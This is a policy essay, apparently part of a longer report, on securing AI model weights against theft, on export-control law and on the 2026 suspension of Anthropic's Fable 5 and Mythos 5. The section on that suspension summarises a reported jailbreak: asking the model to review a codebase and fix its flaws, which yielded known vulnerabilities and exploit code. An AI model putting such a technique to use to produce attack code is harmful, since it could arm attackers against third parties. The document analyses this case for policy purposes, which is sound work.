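A developer's first step is to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, as RAND recommends. Most other protections depend on knowing which machines to protect. Guarding a data centre does little good if a researcher has another copy on a laptop. Researchers at some developers still kept copies on laptops, according to *Security*, a talk by Lisa Thiergart, who leads a project to write a security standard for AI companies. She expected developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

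The second step is to limit who can read the file. Most researchers need to run, test or fine-tune a model, which they can do through software that doesn't give them access to the weights. For riskier operations, such as moving the file, the system can require approval from two people, so that one dishonest or careless employee can't act alone. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software interfaces would ease the disagreement, because fewer researchers would need to read the file to do their jobs.

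The people who remain on the list need vetting. A company can check references and criminal records, watch for unusual behaviour on its systems, and occasionally test whether staff follow the rules. It can't search intelligence files for a job applicant's links to a foreign spy agency or an extremist group. *AI Security Priorities* therefore ranks government-supported background checks for sensitive staff among the ten most cost-effective improvements in the field. Some governments already vet people who work with dangerous pathogens, so for them this would extend an existing practice.

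A developer also inherits the weaknesses of any poorly defended company from which it rents machines or buys software, as the second Fireworks breach illustrates. At the security level RAND recommends for defending against organised criminals, a developer's suppliers should be about as secure as the developer itself.

### Guarded buildings and encrypted processing

Physically protecting weights is much like physically protecting anything else. Guards control the entrances, visitors sign in, and staff sweep the rooms for unfamiliar devices. Sites with stricter security add double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, ban phones and other wireless equipment, and shield the server racks so that they don't emit readable radio signals.

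Encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to do calculations with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by having the processor set up a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read, and the weights stay encrypted until they are inside it. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of which software is running there, so the developer can withhold the decryption key from anything it hasn't approved. This is particularly useful on rented machines, because the developer doesn't have to trust the data centre owner's administrators.

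RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but adoption has been slow. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) estimates that it adds a delay of roughly 10–20% and reports that most models still run without it. Even with confidential computing, the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's own memory, behind access controls. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), so developers still need guards.

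A developer can test these defences by hiring outside specialists to attack its systems and buildings, then fixing the weaknesses they find. For defence against organised criminals, RAND recommends an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team should also test what a disloyal employee could do. At higher security levels, the testers try to extract the weights themselves.

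### A limit on outgoing data

Users need a model's answers, which usually take up far less space than its weights. A developer can therefore place a device between the machines that hold the weights and the rest of the network, and set it to let only a certain amount of data out each day. The time it takes to move a file through is simple to calculate:

time = file size ÷ permitted rate

A model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer that file in about 2.2 hours. A cap of 100 gigabytes a day would lengthen the transfer to ten days, though compressing the file would shorten it.

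The cap gives the security team ten days instead of an evening to notice a theft, though it doesn't prevent one. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to enforce it in hardware, so that it still works even if an intruder controls the software and every alarm fails. They also point out that the cap's main assumption is that the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

This assumption fails for some of the models that matter most under Resolution 1540. The 40-billion-parameter genome model from the earlier illustration would take up only 40 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a thief could extract it under the same cap in less than ten hours. A small biological model needs a much lower cap or other protections.

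A cap on outgoing data can be too low for a popular service. The server group in Rinberg and colleagues' example sends out 1,000 gigabytes of legitimate traffic a day, ten times the cap. A developer can reduce this traffic, for instance by removing the model's working notes before sending an answer. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would damage the service without stopping thieves.

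### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed a common scale for these measures in 2024. Its researchers listed 38 ways to gain access to weights and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They assigned defences to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
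|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disloyal employees, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist organisations | Access only through restricted software, approval by several people, constant testing |
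| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, round-the-clock protection equivalent to that for top-secret material |

Higher levels also require more independent layers of security, because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top of the scale ranged from the belief that SL3 is enough against any attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

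A level describes the likely result of one attack, so it can understate the risk from many attackers. Suppose each attempt on a site has a 5% chance of success. If 20 groups each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Which level does Resolution 1540 imply?

SL3 is the closest match for a resolution about non-state actors, since RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations at that level. SL2 would not be enough, because Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor easily includes an employee who steals a file. RAND excludes insiders from the threats SL2 covers, though it describes them as one of the biggest risks at that level.

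However, a state could steal the weights first and then lose control of them. It would have good reasons to guard them, because they would lose much of their strategic value once everyone had them. But in 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, attackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. A government that stole weights might also pass them to a group it sponsored. That would breach the resolution's first obligation, but the developer could do nothing about it.

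This weakens the distinction between state and non-state thieves but does not eliminate it. Unlike a leak onto the internet, theft by a state would not automatically arm terrorists, but it would create another copy somewhere neither the developer nor its government could inspect. A government could reasonably make SL3 the legal minimum for weapons-capable models and require developers to work towards SL4. Requiring SL5 immediately would make little sense because nobody could comply.

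The measures needed for SL3 will also become more demanding. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable. If a criminal group with a strong model can soon do what only a state agency could do in 2024, SL3 will need measures that RAND reserved for SL4. A law that copied the 2024 list would protect against fewer attackers over time, so the law should instead specify which attackers must be stopped and let officials update the measures.

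### How far away is the highest level?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo, one of the RAND report's lead researchers, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has produced the most detailed plan. Its first draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, is meant to ensure that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

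The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It places everything on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights are kept in smaller enclaves. Each enclave is in a single building, runs only approved software and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted disks. If two buildings share a network, the traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one would not expose it. Only people with the highest of five grades of vetting may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they must do so in pairs.

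Much of this needs preparation years in advance. Developers would have to build new facilities and persuade chip makers to add protections that current chips lack. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough, and whether developers could still train a model across several sites if they had to carry the data between the sites by hand.

The bigger limitation is that a network with no outside connections can't serve customers. The draft is designed mainly for a company that uses its most advanced models internally to automate AI research. RAND had judged that off-the-shelf products couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and called for special hardware that would let a model answer the public without exposing its weights. *AI Security Priorities* still ranks developing this hardware among the field's ten most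 important tasks. For now, a developer that wants SL5 protection for a weapons-capable model would probably have to keep it off the market.

Few governments could give companies the help they would need to meet the highest security levels. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that security rules become stricter as models improve, and that companies get help from their own state's intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5. That is plausible in the United States or China. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre may have no agency with the necessary skills. Even if it has one, the company might not want to show that agency its defences. Such a country could more realistically require an independent assessment and refuse to host weights that lacked one.

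Protecting the weights file would still leave the developer's know-how exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five-level approach to research methods, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Someone can give away a valuable method in a short conversation. This is a more serious problem with rival states than with terrorists, because anyone who steals only the method still has to train a model.

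### What the AI Diffusion Rule required of storage sites

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to turning these ideas into law. It required data-centre operators with advance approval and companies that stored covered weights abroad under the licence exception to meet the same standards for buildings, networks and staff.

For general security, the rule adopted FedRAMP High, the strictest US government baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or a perimeter alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Operators also had to detect tampering with equipment and plan for someone seizing the chips.

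The rule set three requirements specifically for weights. Operators had to store them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. They had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and limit its output to what its legitimate purpose required. If that limit was still high enough for all the weights to be extracted within six months, the interface had to be a narrow one, such as a service for querying or fine-tuning the model.

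For the one-terabyte model, six months corresponds to about 5.5 gigabytes a day, so the earlier cap of 100 gigabytes would have been legal only on a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. The requirement was sensible because it adjusted to the size of the model. The same test would have restricted the 40-gigabyte genome model's interfaces at about 0.2 gigabytes a day if the model's training compute had been high enough for the rule to cover it.

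Operators also had to vet anyone with unescorted access. The rule excluded people on US sanctions lists and people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. Those who had worked for companies based in such a country needed further checks. The sanctions lists include known terrorists, but a sympathiser with a clean record and no connection to China or Russia would have passed. The rule also required a programme to detect insider threats, which was more likely to catch such a person.

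These standards fall somewhere between SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale. Dedicated devices are an SL3 measure and FedRAMP High is an SL4 one, but the rule didn't require confidential computing or hardware enforcement of the data limits. It also didn't limit the number of copies or authorised people. No assessor tested whether a commercial data centre could meet all of the standards at a reasonable cost.

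### Duties in force and companies' promises

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to do this. Signatories must state which attackers their security is designed to stop, and these must include outside non-state attackers and insiders, which is close to the range of SL3. The code's measures include an internal register of where weights are stored, encryption, tight control of access, staff screening and independent testing. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined in 2025.

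The code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than some model whose weights are already public. Like a similar exclusion in the AI Diffusion Rule, this exemption has the weakness of comparing models by general ability instead of by how much they could help with weapons.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less demanding about security. It applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, and follow it or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of protection, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

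The companies' own promises are more specific, but they differ on the main threat. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, it aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations and most insiders. It did not promise to stop the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended only about SL2 for a model that significantly helped people with low or medium resources to make biological or chemical weapons, because it considered such people unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

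That reasoning holds for a lone amateur, but it is less convincing for a well-funded group, which could hire hackers, bribe an employee or buy a copy from criminals who had stolen one. Under Resolution 1540, a government would have to decide which thieves companies must guard against, because it can't show that its controls are "effective" if each company makes that decision for itself.

SB 53 also has a reporting gap. It treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft by a terrorist group might therefore have no duty under that provision to tell the state until someone was hurt. Laboratories that lose a dangerous pathogen must report it to US authorities immediately, even if no one has fallen ill. The same rule for covered weights would cost little to adopt and would give police a chance to find the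 thief before the copies spread.

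## When does sharing a model count as exporting it?

Developers share models with foreign branches, employees, partners and customers. US export law clearly covers sending a weights file abroad, but it probably doesn't cover letting a foreign user query the model, because the user never receives the file. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite view and ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

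### Five ways to share a model

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define an export in two main ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A company also makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

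Not every export needs a licence. Since BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, no entry on the US control list has named model weights. A company can therefore send them to most countries without a licence, unless it knows of a forbidden use or recipient, or BIS has told it to apply for one. The definition of an export still matters, because the licensing system generally doesn't apply to acts that aren't exports.

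| Act | Is it an export under US rules? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the file abroad | Yes | The file leaves the country |
| Storing it on a rented foreign server | Yes, unless it stays encrypted end to end | Who can decrypt it, and which country it is in |
| Giving a foreign employee in the US access to it | Yes, if the employee can read or copy the weights | Whether the access amounts to a "release" |
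| Letting a foreign customer run a locked copy | Yes if the copy goes abroad, probably not if it stays in the US | The machine's location and the strength of the lock |
| Answering a foreign user's prompts | Probably not | The user receives answers, not the model |

A developer that uploads, emails or carries weights from California to Tokyo exports them, even if the recipient is its own branch. If the branch then sends them to Brazil, it re-exports them, and if it gives them to another company in Japan, it makes an in-country transfer. The EAR can require a licence for either.

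Uploading model weights to a rented server in Ireland is normally an export, even if nobody at the cloud company opens the file. But § 734.18 of the EAR makes an exception for unclassified technology and software that the sender encrypts end to end, as long as no third party has the key and the sender doesn't deliberately store the file in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. An encrypted backup in Ireland can therefore fall outside the definition of an export. Running the model there is harder to fit into the exception because the chips have to decrypt the weights, and it is unclear whether confidential computing would be enough to meet the encryption requirement.

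Whether sharing a model with an employee counts as an export depends on whether it "releases" technology to a foreign person, roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases technology when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Using a password or decryption key to bring about a release needs the same permission as the release. An Indian engineer who copies the weights to a test machine in San Francisco has probably received them, but a colleague who runs experiments through software that never exposes the weights probably hasn't. RAND recommends restricted interfaces to protect against theft, and these would therefore also reduce the number of employees who might need licences. EU export law has no general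 equivalent of the US "deemed export" rule and mainly covers technology that leaves the EU.

Whether sharing weights counts as a deemed export also depends on how they are classified. Source code is the text a programmer writes, and object code is the version a computer runs. Showing source code to a foreign colleague in the United States is a deemed export, but giving that colleague object code is not, presumably because people can learn how a program works from its source code but learn little from reading object code. Weights are much like object code, since nobody can learn about toxins by reading the numbers. The AI Diffusion Rule nevertheless classified them as technology, which has no such exclusion. If a court decided that weights were object code, foreign employees could handle them freely inside the United States, and the controls would apply only when the weights left the country.

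Selling a locked copy of a model falls between handing over the file and offering a service. A developer might sell a Warsaw hospital a sealed server that holds encrypted weights and runs only approved software, so the hospital can use the model but can't read the weights. Shipping the server to Warsaw is still an export, unless the encryption exception applies. If a Polish company kept the same server in its New York office, there would be no deemed export unless the company could read the weights. The weapons risk is similar in both cities, because either customer could spend months attacking the hardware.

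Answering prompts, the last of the five acts, is how most people use leading models. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes, companies have relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of this but not proof, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

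### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive computer security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the order, which required a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

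He used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without publication or public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied far beyond those countries, covering a lawyer in Canada, a programmer in Japan and Anthropic's own foreign employees in California.

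Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, but officials later gave some in public. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. A company that both the administration and Anthropic trusted, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model,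 and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the fault was. The company had received only verbal evidence, and it understood the technique to be asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic supported government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by leading developers.

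Anthropic later repeated the technique on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that particular ability from attackers. The comparison is less informative about future jailbreaks. Anthropic had not found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, but it expected that someone eventually would.

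Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress also questioned the procedure in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology, and they requested the facts behind the finding about military intelligence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't need the interagency review that licence applications receive. His answer covers such letters in general but doesn't explain how the department could use the emerging-technology provision without the required notice process.

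### The lawsuit and the withdrawal

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statutes.

Three days later, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees without a licence. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it too. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, remained under the original order, so the public still couldn't use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

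On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. In the letter, reported by Frenkel and Swanson in the New York Times, he wrote that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government to address the risks". The main technical step was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic, it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

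Legion then dropped its suit, according to its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The department's reading of the law therefore remains untested. In his July testimony, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Is access a release?

Some export lawyers support the government's position. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds it persuasive because export controls have always covered intangible technology, and officials who fear a leak can stop the transfer first and examine the details later. But this argument assumes that answering a prompt transfers something the law controls.

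Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is not an export. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology, because neither reveals the technology. A Fable user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. If this use isn't a release, the department had no power to restrict foreign users inside the United States.

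This is the strongest argument in the dispute, and a similar one applies to users abroad. For them, the main question is whether the item left the country. The letter required a licence for the model, which stayed on Anthropic's or its partners' servers when users abroad received its answers.

The department would also have trouble with the EAR's exemption for published software and technology, which the Harvard Law Review essay describes as a plausible defence for Anthropic. Fable 5 was exported only if using it counts as receiving it. But in that case Anthropic had given the model to anyone who signed up, which looks a lot like publishing it. The department could reply that an item counts as published only if recipients may pass it on without restriction, and that Anthropic's terms impose restrictions. The defence would be weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

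ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights, was still formally on the list in June 2026. The essay also says the department couldn't rely on such an entry because it had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, which is wrong about the entry's status. But enforcing the entry wouldn't have justified the letter, because it controlled only the weights file, not access to the model through an interface.

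### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein suggests the government might instead treat a model's individual answers as exports. The developer plainly releases each answer to the user, and an answer could count as technology if it contained information necessary for developing or using a controlled item.

This theory fits the law better than the claim that access releases the whole model, but it supports a much narrower order. If a model gives a foreign user an unpublished design for a listed centrifuge part, the developer has probably exported controlled technology, just as an engineer who emailed the same design would have. The theory doesn't cover recipes, poems or information that is already public, and a company can't release an answer that the model hasn't generated yet. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, Lutnick's letter mentioned no particular outputs and no controlled items that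 they would help to build.

A government could still defend a complete ban as a precaution, arguing that the developer's filters can't reliably stop the controlled answers. The central issue would then be how well the filters work, which is what the two sides disagreed about in June.

### Does distillation turn access into a release?

The department could also argue that access to a model gradually gives away the technology, because users can extract the model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this.

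The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which a skilled person can sometimes do with great effort. The EAR still don't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. The comparison helps but isn't decisive, because BIS wrote that exclusion specifically for object code and could decide that distillation is easier or more dangerous.

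The better objection is that ordinary use isn't distillation. A customer who received 100,000 tokens a day would need about 137,000 years to collect the 5 trillion used in the earlier illustration. Collecting 10 million tokens on virology would take only 100 days, so narrow distillation is a possibility for a determined customer. Even then, the result is a different model with its own weights. The distillation argument could justify limits on bulk collection or on long series of specialised questions, but not requiring a licence before every foreign user's first prompt.

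### Writing a clause that covers the file

To control weights without restricting ordinary use, a clause should name the weights as the controlled item. The June order applied to "models", which left people unsure whether it meant the file, the service or both. The clause should define a transfer as giving someone a copy of the weights, or the practical ability to read or copy them. That includes supplying a decryption key or letting a customer download the changes made by fine-tuning.

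It should then state explicitly that answering prompts is not a transfer of the weights, wherever the user is. This exclusion should apply only if the weights stay on machines that the developer or an approved host controls and the interface can't be used to extract them. The AI Diffusion Rule's limits on how much data an interface could send out could serve as a template for the second condition. A separate sentence should preserve existing controls on answers that contain restricted technology, so that a developer can't avoid them by having a model deliver the information.

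A licensing office could approve locked copies more readily than ordinary ones if independent testers had tried to break the lock, but it should still count them as transfers because the customer has the machine that holds them. For employees, the clause could require vetting everyone who can read the file, whatever their nationality. A rule limited to foreign nationals would not cover American insiders and could exclude foreign researchers whom the developer needs to fix a dangerous fault.

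A clause like this gives up the power that Lutnick used in June. Officials couldn't use export controls to suspend a service after someone found a jailbreak, or to stop a suspicious customer from asking the model questions. They would need a separate law on services, with rules on customer checks, monitoring and emergency suspension. US sanctions law already partly works this way. It can restrict dealings with a target as well as transfers of goods, and its Russia programme covers some cloud services. But one of the main sanctions statutes protects "informational materials", and Legion argued that this covered Fable and its answers.

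The loss is easier to accept because a provider can repair a service it hosts. Anthropic added its new classifier for all Fable 5 users within three weeks of the letter, which it couldn't have done for a copy of the weights on someone else's server.

### What carries over to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The department's concern in June was cyberattacks, which Resolution 1540 doesn't cover. The US government has a stronger legal basis for acting on the weapons the resolution does cover. Just Security notes that the 2018 act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The EAR also restrict US companies from knowingly supporting such development abroad, even through a service. If a developer learned that a customer was using its model to work on nerve agents, the government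 could act without arguing that each of the model's answers was an export. It would still struggle to show that every foreign user posed that risk.

Rozenshtein's theory about answers is also more useful here. Export lists already describe technology for centrifuges, chemical plant and dangerous pathogens in some detail, so officials could specify what a model must not reveal to unlicensed foreign users. But much of the advice that would help a novice is in published papers, which the EAR exempt.

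Nationality is a poor test for Resolution 1540, because the resolution's definition of a non-state actor does not depend on citizenship. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' citizenship in June, it could have kept Fable 5 running for every American, including any who knew the jailbreak. A rule against terrorism would have to be based on what users ask for and, for the most sensitive abilities, on who they are and where they work.

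An "is informed" letter is most useful in an emergency, when officials need to stop the transfer of a particular file within hours. But it gives other developers no guidance on what to control, and it isn't a control-list entry. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on the US list for items that no other entry covers, to publish the technical features that concern it. BIS could send a letter first and replace it with a 0Y521 entry once it had worked out which features to list.

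## May a state stop a developer from publishing weights?

A licence requirement for sharing weights would be much weaker if a developer could avoid it by publishing them. Export law usually deliberately exempts publication. However, the Dutch government once required a licence to publish a scientific paper on bird flu, and a court cited Resolution 1540 in support of the government. In the United States, the free-speech question is unsettled, though a short review before release would probably have a better chance in court than an open-ended ban.

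### Why export law exempts what is public

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once someone has "published" them, meaning that the public can get them and pass them on without restriction. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing, and so does submitting a manuscript to a journal for publication.

The multilateral control lists make similar exceptions for information in the public domain and for basic scientific research. They define basic research as work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and isn't aimed mainly at a practical goal. A university's genome model, trained to study how genes work, might qualify as basic research, but a company's chatbot is very unlikely to.

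These exemptions make sense for textbooks. A licence requirement can't keep a book from a foreign reader who can order it, and scientists need to publish without asking officials first. Harvard Law Review says the US exemption broadly reflects constitutional values of free access to information.

If a government lists weights as controlled items but exempts published material, a developer in California needs a licence to email the file to one engineer in Toronto, but not to post it on Hugging Face, where anyone can download it, including terrorist groups. The AI Diffusion Rule worked this way, and the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its title from this odd result. The US government's newer voluntary review of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models as well, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

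The US exemption covers the act of posting, but the European one covers technology that "has been made available", which a court could read as only what was already public. On that reading, the first upload of a new model could need a licence, while later copies would not. The Dutch government's position in 2012 depended on a similar reading.

### The Dutch licence for a flu paper

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it. The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* outlines the method. As few as three mutations let the virus attach to cells in the nose and windpipe, and two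 more appeared after the team passed it from sick ferrets to healthy ones.

Fouchier sent the results to the American journal *Science*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the paper and a similar one submitted to *Nature*, and the board recommended removing details that could help someone misuse the work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power to enforce its recommendation.

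Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication outright but had no law that allowed it. They instead used the EU's export regulation for dual-use items, and told Fouchier he needed a licence to send the manuscript out for publication. In a letter to parliament in February 2012, the Dutch government called scientific freedom a pillar of civilisation but warned that open communication could also spread knowledge to people who would misuse it.

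Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence, but he faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, and he eventually applied. The government held an international meeting of experts on 23 April and announced four days later that it would grant the licence, according to a letter from the Dutch government (2012). *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus went to court anyway to challenge the principle. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher who read the judgments, told The Trench that the court referred to Resolution 1540 and non-proliferation in its arguments. The court upheld the licence requirement and so rejected Fouchier's claim that his work was exempt as basic research. That claim was hard to sustain because, as van der Bruggen recalls, Fouchier had elsewhere described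 the research as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Fouchier told a Dutch newspaper that the verdict "stunned" him (Dutch News' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013)).

On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the government's favour, because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing left to gain from the case. In the appeal court's view, the Haarlem court should never have heard it. The government still regarded the outcome as a vindication, but it no longer had a valid judgment on the main point.

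The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or applied, or whether the government could demand a licence at all. Neither court said whether a scientist would need a licence to publish in a Dutch journal or speak at a conference. Van der Bruggen thought that researchers should assume the 2012 requirement was still in force, and that anyone who objected should sue before applying for a licence.

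The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) reviewed the affair in *Improving biosecurity* (2013) and wanted a permanent commission to advise scientists. The government declined, preferring its own export and biosecurity offices, and the academy complained of "the same uncertainty as before", according to Erasmus Magazine.

The Fouchier case is a precedent for using weapons-related export controls against publication, but it is legally weak and applies imperfectly to weights. The question about Dutch journals would be easier to answer for weights, because the EU's 2009 regulation counts making technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, and a public download page does that. But Fouchier's manuscript explained how to alter a particular virus that was already on the control list. A general-purpose model isn't tied to a listed item in this way, so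 a European government would first have to add weights to the list. An editor also can't cut a dangerous paragraph from a weights file as they could from a paper.

### Encryption code and printable guns

American judges would start with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing systems that block speech before it is published.

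The nearest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence to post strong encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written such a program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled 2–1 in his favour. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline for a final decision and no court review. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* isn't binding law.

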